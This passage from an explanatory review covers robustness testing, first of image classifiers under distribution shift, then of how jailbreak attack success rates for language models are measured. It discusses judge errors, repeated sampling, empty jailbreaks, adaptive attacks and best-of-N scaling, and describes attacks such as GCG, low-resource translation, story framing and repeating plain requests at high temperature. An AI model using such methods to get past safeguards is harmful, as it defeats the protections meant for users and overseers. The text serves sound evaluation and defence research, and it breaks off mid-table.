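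One of the natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers had collected by repeating the original procedure. Effective robustness there had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated weather, and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks. The other natural shifts gave similar results overall. Training on much more data was the main thing that helped, but it didn't always work, and one model trained on 300 times as much data as usual showed no improvement.

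Adversarial training did help with some natural changes. Taori and colleagues tested each model on the video frame it handled worst among nearby frames that looked similar to people. On two datasets, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points. This makes sense, since small differences between frames are the natural change most like a small attack. But adversarial training also lowered the models' general accuracy. On the worst frames in the first dataset, adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ResNet-50 models, so a user would still have been better off without the defence.

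The results were better on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. So whether robustness to attacks carries over depends heavily on the distribution shift.

Adversarial training can also do harm by changing which features a model relies on. For example, if most water birds in a set of photographs appear in front of water, a model may learn to use the background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed the effect of adversarial training on reliance on such misleading features in a simple linear model. Training against attacks of limited Euclidean length made the model rely more on the misleading feature. When the limit was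 instead on the largest change to any one value, this happened only if the misleading feature had a larger scale than the real one.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that the opposite can also happen. When the misleading feature was only moderately correlated with the answer, training on data perturbed under that second kind of limit often made a model rely on it less. The same happened with a very strong correlation if the real feature was easy to learn. They used theory and artificial data, so they can explain how both outcomes are possible but not which is more common in practice.

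Non-adversarial corruptions look like a better substitute for real conditions, but how much better depends on which corruptions and conditions researchers compare. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared the models' scores on digitally altered images with their scores on photographs taken at night or in rain, snow or fog. The correlation was 0.759 overall and 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. A model's score on the worst of the 15 corruptions predicted real performance slightly better than its average score did.

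Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that photographing bad conditions is unnecessary. This seems too strong given their own results for fog and night. They also compared raw scores, so the overall correlation is probably high partly because better models do better on everything, an effect that Taori and colleagues had removed.

The choice of corruptions also matters. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) notes that robustness to artificial blur predicts robustness to real blur well, while robustness to many other standard corruptions predicts little about robustness to natural shifts. Its method for selecting corruptions gave better predictions than existing benchmarks.

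The problem was still open in 2026, when *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* compared several ways of training vision transformers and found that the models ranked differently on a standard set of corruptions than under natural shifts. Two of the methods had only one run each on the corruption test, so the result is weak on its own, but it fits the earlier pattern.

Wei and colleagues got mixed results when they used synthetic corruptions to predict a model's overall performance on rephotographed pictures, but they were better able to predict which pictures it would get wrong. They made 18 corrupted versions of each picture and used the average probability the model gave the right label as the picture's score. The 20% of pictures with the lowest scores included 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions, compared with 58% and 36% when they ranked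 pictures by the model's confidence on the originals. Most of the predictive power disappeared when they gave each picture the score of another picture from the same class, so the score reflected something about the individual picture. Under the most extreme print conditions, the score predicted failures hardly better than guessing.

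## What an attack success rate measures

Testers rarely disagree about how many times an image classifier failed, because a failure is a wrong label. Failures of language models are harder to count. Testers have to choose which harmful requests to test, how many attempts the attacker gets for each, and which answers are bad enough to count as failures. The attack success rate (ASR) depends on all of these choices, so two careful tests of the same model can produce very different rates.

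In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat an attack success rate as a measurement and ask what it measures. They use the analogy of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These numbers describe the patients in the trial. Anyone who concludes that the new treatment is better also makes a claim about future patients and assumes that three-year survival is the right basis for comparison. Researchers make the same kind of inference when they call their new jailbreak more effective because it succeeds on 65% of requests and an older one succeeds on 40%.

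### The quantity behind the number

The underlying quantity that a measured number is meant to estimate is its estimand. For an ASR, this is the probability that an attack achieves a goal. To define it, a tester has to specify the success criteria (which answers count as failures of the model), a distribution of goals (which harmful requests attackers make, and how often) and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed. In symbols,

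$$a = \Pr_{g\sim G}\big[s(r_g, g)=1\big]$$

where $g$ is a goal from the distribution $G$, $r_g$ is the answer the attacker ends up with under the stated conditions, and $s$ is 1 if that answer meets the success criteria and 0 otherwise.

The ASR is an estimate of $a$, which can't be observed directly. It uses a list of requests in place of $G$ and a judge in place of $s$.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the conclusion would follow from comparing the estimands, the quantities the ASRs are meant to estimate. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another can't show which treatment is better, however many patients take part. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately estimates its estimand. Both requirements depend on a sensible definition of success. A tester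 could define a harmful answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and count such answers perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

Even if every response is judged correctly, the same results can produce several different ASRs. Suppose a tester tries three prompt templates once each on ten goals. The first template works on goals 1 to 4, the second on goals 4 to 7, and the third on goals 7 and 8.

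| Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|
| Share of all 30 attempts that succeed | 33% |
| Share of goals achieved by the best single template | 40% |
| Share of goals achieved by at least one template | 80% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the second calculation and others for the third. The 40% is relevant to an attacker who must choose one template, though it is probably a little too high for new goals, because the tester picked the template after seeing its results on these ten. The 80% is relevant if the attacker can try all three. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a defender who looks only at the best single configuration may block that one and miss requests that still succeed with other versions of the same attack.

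### More attempts, higher scores

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They reported an ASR of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to find text to add to a request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the two attacks had very different numbers of chances to succeed. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. For each request, Huang's team drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG had 500 steps to improve its added text, but the team drew only one answer per request from the result.

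If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ (the elicitation probability) and the attempts are independent, all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Nearly 100% |

Because Generation Exploitation gets 392 tries, a prompt that works 1% of the time would count as a success in 98% of its tests, but in only 1% of tests with a single answer. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but the 89% and 31% success rates don't establish that. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the different texts it produces during its search.

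Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the original paper's claim that the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting. A single answer had about a 20% chance of succeeding under all settings except the highest temperatures (temperature is the main setting for randomness). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily with temperature.

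This can happen because the average hides how success is spread across requests. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, while at a high temperature every request succeeds 20% of the time. A single answer succeeds 20% of the time in both cases. With 49 answers per request, the ASR is still 20% at the low temperature but almost 100% at the high one. (How an ASR grows with the number of attempts depends on this spread, which a later section takes up.)

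The number of attempts also affects comparisons between jailbreaks and plain requests, which are sent without any attack. Junjie Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, giving each jailbreak about 50 attempts but the plain requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, plain requests had an ASR of 31%, the best jailbreak had 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, the ASR was 83%. They used a different judge, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, repeating a plain request probably works about as well as many elaborate methods, and a new jailbreak should have to outperform repetition.

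But some of those extra successes may not be real. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times at an ordinary temperature, then applied several judges to the responses.

| Judge | ASR with one answer | ASR with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
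| Qwen3 model with detailed scoring instructions | 0% | 50% |
| Informal review by a person | Not reported | About 42% |

The classifier in the second row comes from the Generation Exploitation paper. Chouldechova and colleagues used it for their 83% result, so that figure is probably too high as well. But even the human reviewer found successes on about 42% of the requests, all of which the model had appeared to refuse when asked once, so one refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the next time.

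The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two on another model, Vicuna 7B: one hides the request in a story, and the other keeps rephrasing it. When the story attack was allowed one answer per request and the rephrasing attack up to 25, they scored 32% and 64%. When each was allowed up to five, they scored 66% and 16%. The second test also cut the rephrasing attack's starting points from five to one, which may have contributed to the reversal.

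Readers often can't check for such differences. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Unless a paper's researchers kept detailed records of individual attempts, nobody can later recalculate its results on a common basis.

### Test requests that aren't harmful

An attack success rate is meaningful only if it is wrong for a model to comply with the test requests. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Without any jailbreak, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall, and with up to 94% in some categories. Rates this high mean either that the models were very unsafe or that the requests were a poor test.

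Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one of them would clearly have violated the policy, answering seven would have been borderline, and answering two would clearly have been acceptable. Many of the ten asked whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it. When asked if it could help produce many social media posts for a campaign, Llama 3 asked which issues to cover. It refused the request whose answer would clearly have been a violation, which was about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

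Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban. Given the requests used in the test, that figure is poor evidence that the models broke that ban.

Other lists have similar flaws. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular list, ask for bomb-making instructions. A model that complied with only those requests would have an ASR of about 5%. Another list includes the question "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?" without giving any symptoms. AdvBench was nonetheless the most reused list in the 76 papers on red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026).

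In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to build a better list, starting with 1,823 questions from six existing ones. They looked for specific questions that models refuse without a jailbreak and whose answers would have no innocent use. They ended up with 200, most of which they had to rewrite.

ASRs are also hard to compare between topics, because a higher ASR for adult content than for crime may only mean that the adult-content requests were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from real traffic, because the rates would then measure how often the system complies with the harmful requests users send on each topic.

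### Empty jailbreaks

Many early papers counted any answer without a refusal as a success, even when the answer would be useless to an attacker. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues reported a 43% success rate in jailbreaking GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. They printed part of an answer that appeared to give instructions for making a bomb. Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, read the full answers and found them generally vacuous or incoherent. A jailbreak is called empty when the model complies but provides nothing useful.

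Their alternative, StrongREJECT, asks a judge model whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. With the last two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared its scoring method, StrongREJECT, and several older ones with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 higher than people did on average, while StrongREJECT scored them only 0.01 higher. The phrase search also tended to rank weak jailbreaks above strong ones. Its ranking of 17 jailbreak methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

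Souly and colleagues traced much of the problem to jailbreaks making models less capable. In two experiments, models answered prompts significantly worse when the prompts were rewritten in the style of various jailbreaks. An attack can therefore get past a model's refusals but leave the model too impaired to help the attacker.

Researchers still use the old method of searching for refusal phrases. Wan and colleagues found it in 14 of the 76 papers they reviewed, sometimes alongside other judges. Nguyen and colleagues showed how much this method can change a result when they tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Across three models, the ASR was 96.0% when they searched for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a Qwen3 model judged the answers using the StrongREJECT instructions. Of the 50 final answers from Vicuna that they read, 31 only translated the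 request back into English.

Huang and colleagues wrote a separate marking guide for each of their 200 questions. Each guide lists the facts and steps an attacker would need, 4.3 on average, and the judge checks which of them the model's answer contains. Some jailbreaks with reported ASRs above 90% scored far lower under this system, and the best of the ten methods tested averaged about 30%.

But the older ASRs are shares of goals achieved, while the GuidedBench score is the average share of the marking guide that the answers cover. A jailbreak that always supplies 30% of the necessary details would score 30%, and so would a much more dangerous one that supplies everything 30% of the time and nothing otherwise. The questions and models also differed, so the drop from 90% to 30% doesn't show that two-thirds of the earlier successes were false.

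There is better evidence that the guides make judging more accurate. Huang and colleagues used a language model to pick out answers that only restated the request, though a few may have contained something harmful. A search for refusal phrases counted 88% of these answers as successes, a widely used classifier from the HarmBench benchmark counted 64%, and the guided judge counted 5%. On 700 randomly chosen answers, the guided judge agreed with one human expert 97% of the time and with another 95% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 93% of the time. Older judges also made the opposite mistake, such as marking a harmful answer as safe because it came with disclaimers.

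### How judge errors change the result

Two error rates determine how a judge affects an ASR. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successful. If the true success rate is $a$, the judge correctly marks a share $\text{TPR}\cdot a$ of all attacks as successes and wrongly adds a share $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$, so

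$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, but it misses more successes on A and raises more false alarms on B. More test requests wouldn't close the gap. Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction:

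$$a = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For system A this is (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16), or 50%. A tester using this formula needs human labels for a sample of answers from each system, because the judge's error rates can differ between systems. They can also differ between attacks, since some attacks produce garbled text that the judge is more likely to mislabel.

Wan and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 520 requests each, then had a person and eight automated judges assess the same 1,040 answers. The person judged that the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

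| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer, mainly because it missed many of that model's answers containing fake news or fake reviews. The moderation tool made Llama 3 look more dangerous because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The other six judges put the two models within one percentage point of each other.

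Judges disagree partly about what harm means. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, some judges flagged the story as violent, while others treated it as a harmless parody. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. The ASR also depends on the cut-off for success. When one judge rated the GCG answers from 1 to 5, counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, and counting only ratings of 5 gave 1.3%.

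An imperfect judge can still distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 90%, but not 4% from 5%. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that disables a model's internal refusal mechanism, and its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, depending on which of the eight judges scored it.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. The ASR was about 45% by the human labels. Precision is the share of a judge's reported successes that are real, and recall is the TPR. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

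| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models with a short, untuned prompt, so a larger model or a better prompt might do much better. They were also easy to mislead. Gao added a polite refusal to the start of answers that they had correctly labeled as harmful, and left the harmful text in place. The models then changed their labels on 39% to 88% of these answers, while the classifier hardly ever changed its label.

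Gao recommends multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this lowers the ASR from 53% to 44%, which is close to the true rate. But precision depends on how common real successes are, so this correction can fail badly on other data. The classifier's FPR in this test works out to about 16%. At the same error rates, an attack with a true success rate of 5% would have an expected ASR of 20%, and multiplying by the precision from Gao's test would reduce it only to 17%. The formula based on TPR and FPR would give the correct 5%.

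Even a judge's TPR and FPR may not carry over from one test to another. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the successes in Gao's data but only 27 of the 48 (56%) that the annotator found in the test by Wan and colleagues. The annotators may have had different standards, but a researcher who assumed the 97% rate for the second test would have greatly overestimated the share of successes the classifier caught.

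*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four judges often did little better than chance when measured against thousands of human labels on the results of attacks. The researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so accuracy across a full test would be higher. But the difficult answers largely determine the ASR. In the test by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, yet 39 of the 48 real successes were among the other 112.

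Repeated attempts make false positives more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 such answers. A real 1% chance of success per attempt would give the same result, so you can't tell from the ASR whether the model occasionally fails or the judge does. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that such errors inflate the ASR most for attacks that generate many candidates. It recommends collecting several flagged answers for each goal before counting a success.

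### Successes that don't repeat

A single success also doesn't show that an attack works reliably. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluated attacks by ASR alone, although an attack with a high ASR may not work consistently from one run to the next. They propose measuring stability as the standard deviation of an attack's success rates across requests. A lower value means the attack is more stable.

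This formula measures how much an attack's success rate varies between requests, not how predictable each attempt is. An attack that works half the time on every request has a standard deviation of zero, so it counts as perfectly stable even though nobody could predict the result of the next attempt. The standard deviation rises to 0.5 for an attack that always works on half the requests and never on the rest, even though repeating it on the same request always gives the same result.

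Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count an attack as successful only if the judge returns a "harmful" verdict ten times in a row. In their main tests of four attacks, this lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. One attack's ASR fell from 96% to 80%.

The drop disappeared when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it gave the same verdict on the same answer every time. They attribute all of the drop to randomness in the judge. It is therefore evidence that many answers were borderline for this judge. It doesn't show that many of the attacks worked only by luck, or how often the attacked model would produce a harmful answer again. A judge at temperature zero can still be wrong, because it can repeat the same mistake.

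How often an attack needs to work depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants a dangerous set of instructions needs to obtain it only once, but someone who builds an automated service on a jailbroken model needs the attack to work nearly every time. If an attack works on half of all attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 99.9%, and the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.1%. A paper can report either percentage, but if it reports only one, it should explain which kind of attacker that percentage applies to.

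### When a success needs no rate

Most of these problems don't arise when testers only want to know whether a failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of attacks from their criticism and describe it as a kind of "existence proof". If a company claims that its assistant will never reveal a customer's password, one real leak proves the claim wrong. It doesn't matter whether the tester needed one attempt or 10,000, or whether the request was typical. The judge's average error rate doesn't matter either, since a person can check the leaked password. The developers also get an example to study and try to fix.

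By the same reasoning, an ASR gives a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. If people have confirmed successes on 30 of 100 harmful requests, then an attacker with the same access and number of attempts can succeed on at least 30 of them. This helps a developer decide whether a safeguard is ready. It doesn't show that the system is less safe than another on which a different attack succeeded on 10 of the 100, because the second attack may have been weaker. A test with no successes doesn't prove that a system is safe either, however many attempts it involved.

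Even an existence proof needs someone to check it, as the empty bomb instructions in Scots Gaelic showed.

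## When worst-case tests understate the danger

An attack success rate is a lower bound, and it can be far below what an attacker could achieve. A test that its designers call worst-case may cover too narrow a range of attacks, search that range badly or stop after too few attempts.

These shortfalls compound. Suppose a determined attacker could get harmful answers to 80 of 100 requests. The type of attack in the test might work on only 40 of those, the search might find a working version for 30 of the 40, and 10 of the 30 might produce a harmful answer within the attempts allowed. The tester would then report an attack success rate of 10%, although a determined attacker could reach 80%.

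### Too narrow a range of attacks

Most robustness scores for image classifiers assume a single type of limit on the attacker, often on the largest change to any one pixel value. Other tests limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the sum of the sizes of all the changes. These limits allow very different images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker turns ten of them from 0 to 1, the changes add up to 10. A limit of 8/255 per value rules out this attack, because each of the ten changes is about 32 times the limit, but it allows small changes across the whole picture that add up to about 96. A classifier trained to withstand faint changes everywhere may have little protection against large changes to a few pixels.

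RobustBench, a public ranking, had scored ten CIFAR-10 classifiers under the limit of 8 steps per value. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) attacked the same classifiers under all three types of limit and compared the results with the usual score.

| How the types of attack are combined | Mean drop from the usual score |
|---|---|
| Average over the types | 12.3 points |
| Worst type | 23.5 points |

The ten models' usual scores average about 64%, so the worst type would leave them at about 40%. Attacks with a limit on the sum of the changes consistently did the most damage. (Talluri's abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst type, but according to the results that gap is 11.2 points.)

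The size of the drop depends on how much change each limit allows, and there is no agreed way to decide which limit on the sum is as strict as 8 steps per value. Talluri tried sums from 1 to 10, and a looser limit would have produced a larger drop. The audit is also the work of one independent researcher on ten models. It is good evidence that a model's score against one type of attack is a poor predictor of its scores against others, but the figure of 23.5 points may not hold elsewhere.

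The true worst-case score may be even lower than Talluri's figure, which is the lowest of the scores for the separate types, because a real attacker could choose the type separately for each picture. Suppose a model withstands one type on 70% of pictures and another on 50%. Its lowest score is 50%, but if the two types never succeed on the same picture, the model withstands both on only 20% of pictures.

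In an earlier benchmark that Talluri summarises, Dai and colleagues tested 16 models with nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Even when a model's average score improved, its score against the worst attack was below random guessing. The strongest attacks may account for much of this poor performance, because a strong enough attack will defeat any classifier.

Tests of language models can be too narrow in the same way. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a low failure rate when injected instructions reached GPT-5.6 directly through chat, but a higher one when they arrived through tools and outside content. Testing only through chat would therefore understate the risk for an agent that reads web pages and email.

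### Too weak a search

A test can allow the right attacks and still fail to find the ones that succeed. The defence that Uesato and colleagues reduced from 75% accuracy to zero was an early example, and later re-tests found the same problem across the field. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no manual tuning, and ran it on more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, they measured lower accuracy than the original researchers had, often by more than ten percentage points.

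A common cause is gradient masking. Some defences make the gradient tiny, noisy or misleading without removing the failures. Attacks that follow the gradient then miss those failures, and the model appears robust. This can happen by accident. Li and colleagues found it in models trained with TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and other settings.

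Defences that involve randomness are especially easy to test badly. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model, which is meant to remove the attack too. Earlier tests of these defences used incorrect gradients and too few random draws of the noise. The number of draws matters because a classifier may label the same attacked picture correctly after one draw and wrongly after the next. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both mistakes, the measured robustness collapsed, even for versions that took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

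One sign that a test is too weak is a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one. An attacker who can see the model's parameters can also run any attack that ignores them, so a white-box attack that does worse must be missing failures. But a test can pass this check and still be too weak. Guo and colleagues designed an attack that did better than AutoAttack, the standard strong test, on 16 of 20 defended models, which means AutoAttack had missed failures too.

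Some testers now use AI agents to search for attacks, which adds a new reason to doubt that a defence is robust just because an attack failed. In a 2025 benchmark by Nicholas Carlini and others, one agent broke 75% of defences written as clean exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' real code. Another broke 54% and 21%. Agents have improved greatly since then, but the gap shows that an agent's failure to break a defence may only mean that it had trouble working with the code.

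### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Even a strong general-purpose search can miss weaknesses that someone who understands the defence would exploit. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design or adjust the attack. Testing with adaptive attacks matters most when the earlier test used a fixed list of known attacks. Suppose a filter blocks 98 of the 100 attacks on a public list. The attack success rate on the list is 2%, but an attacker who learns which two get through can write more like them, and may then succeed nearly every time.

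Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including protective instructions, further training of the model and filters on its inputs. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, but they had usually tested against a fixed set of attacks, or against an automated search that had little computing power and wasn't designed with the defence in mind. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and searched much harder, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

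The original figures may have been accurate for the attacks tested. A near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list applies to an attacker who copies known attacks and gives up when they fail. The rate above 90% applies to a skilled attacker with time and money who targets this particular defence. A defence that stops only the first kind of attacker can still be worth having, since copying is easy and common, but its developers can't claim that it is robust in the worst case.

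A better search can greatly increase an attack's success rate. Geisler and colleagues, whose work Talluri also summarises, changed only the goal that an automated attack optimises. Their version doubled the success rate against Llama 3 and raised it from 2% to 50% against a defended model that was the same in both tests.

### How the rate grows with the number of attempts

The third shortfall is easier to calculate. The formula for repeated attempts applies to a single request with a fixed chance of success, but an ASR covers many requests with different chances. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives how the ASR grows with repeated attempts when those chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.

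A Beta distribution has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is also the ASR with one attempt. The smaller $\alpha$ is, the more requests have a chance close to zero. The derivation has four steps:

1. A request with a chance $\theta$ per attempt withstands $N$ independent attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$.
2. The share of all requests that withstand $N$ attempts is the average of this quantity over the Beta distribution:

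$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\frac{1}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\int_0^1 \theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{N+\beta-1}\,d\theta=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

3. The constant $B(\alpha,\beta)$ equals $\Gamma(\alpha)\Gamma(\beta)/\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Substituting this gives an exact result:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

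4. When $N$ is large, the last fraction is close to $N^{-\alpha}$, so

$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Feng and colleagues use $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$ in their simulations. With these values the ASR is 0.4/4.4, or 9%, at one attempt. The constant in front of $N^{-\alpha}$ is 1.69, and $100^{-0.4}$ is 0.158, so the approximation gives 73% at 100 attempts. The exact formula gives 74%. (The approximation is useless for very small $N$. At one attempt it gives −69%.)

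The table compares this case with two others that have the same ASR at one attempt. In one, every request has a 9% chance of succeeding. In the other, 9% of requests always succeed and the rest never do.

| Attempts | Beta distribution, $\alpha=0.4$, $\beta=4$ | Same chance for every request | 9% always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% | 9% |
| 100 | 74% | Nearly 100% | 9% |
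| 1,000 | 89% | 100% | 9% |

The last two columns show the extremes. If attempts are independent, then for a given ASR at one attempt, ASR grows fastest when the chances are equal and does not grow at all when they are all-or-nothing. An ASR of 9% at one attempt is therefore consistent with anything from 9% to nearly 100% at 100 attempts. A tester who publishes only the one-attempt figure leaves out most of what a persistent attacker would want to know.

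The exponent $\alpha$ has a simple interpretation. After $N$ attempts, the requests that have never succeeded are mostly those with a chance below about 1 in $N$. In the example, 12% of requests have a chance below 1 in 1,000, and 11% withstand 1,000 attempts. How quickly the remaining requests give way depends on how many have chances very close to zero. With $\alpha=0.4$, ten times as many attempts leave 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken. With $\alpha=0.15$, they leave 71%, and with $\alpha=1$ they leave 10%. (One passage in the paper associates a small $\alpha$ with rapid growth, but the formula implies the opposite.)

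The last few requests can take an attacker a very large number of attempts. In the example, reaching an ASR of 95% takes about 6,600 attempts per request, and reaching 99% takes about 370,000. An attacker who wants any harmful answer needs far fewer, while one who wants the answer to a particular request may need only a few attempts or a great many.

### Forecasting from a small test

If the chances really do follow a Beta distribution, a tester can estimate the ASR for a large number of attempts from a much smaller test. Feng and colleagues make $n$ attempts on every request, count the successes for each and find the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best explain the counts. They then start from the measured ASR@$n$ and extend it:

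$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, if the ASR is 74% at 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is $1-0.26\times 0.40$, or about 90%.

The simpler alternative is to treat each request's observed success rate as its true chance. This works badly for rare successes. A request with a 1 in 1,000 chance has a 90% probability of never succeeding in 100 attempts, and the simple method would then estimate its chance as zero. Yet the request has a 63% probability of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Fitting a distribution accounts for such requests, because the number of requests with one or two successes is evidence about how many others had a small chance of success but showed none.

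Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 harmful requests. They used three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. For each combination they made 10,000 attempts on every request to find the true ASR@1,000, then tried to forecast it from 100 attempts per request. These are four of the results for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Attack | Judge | Measured ASR@1,000 | Simple forecast | Fitted forecast |
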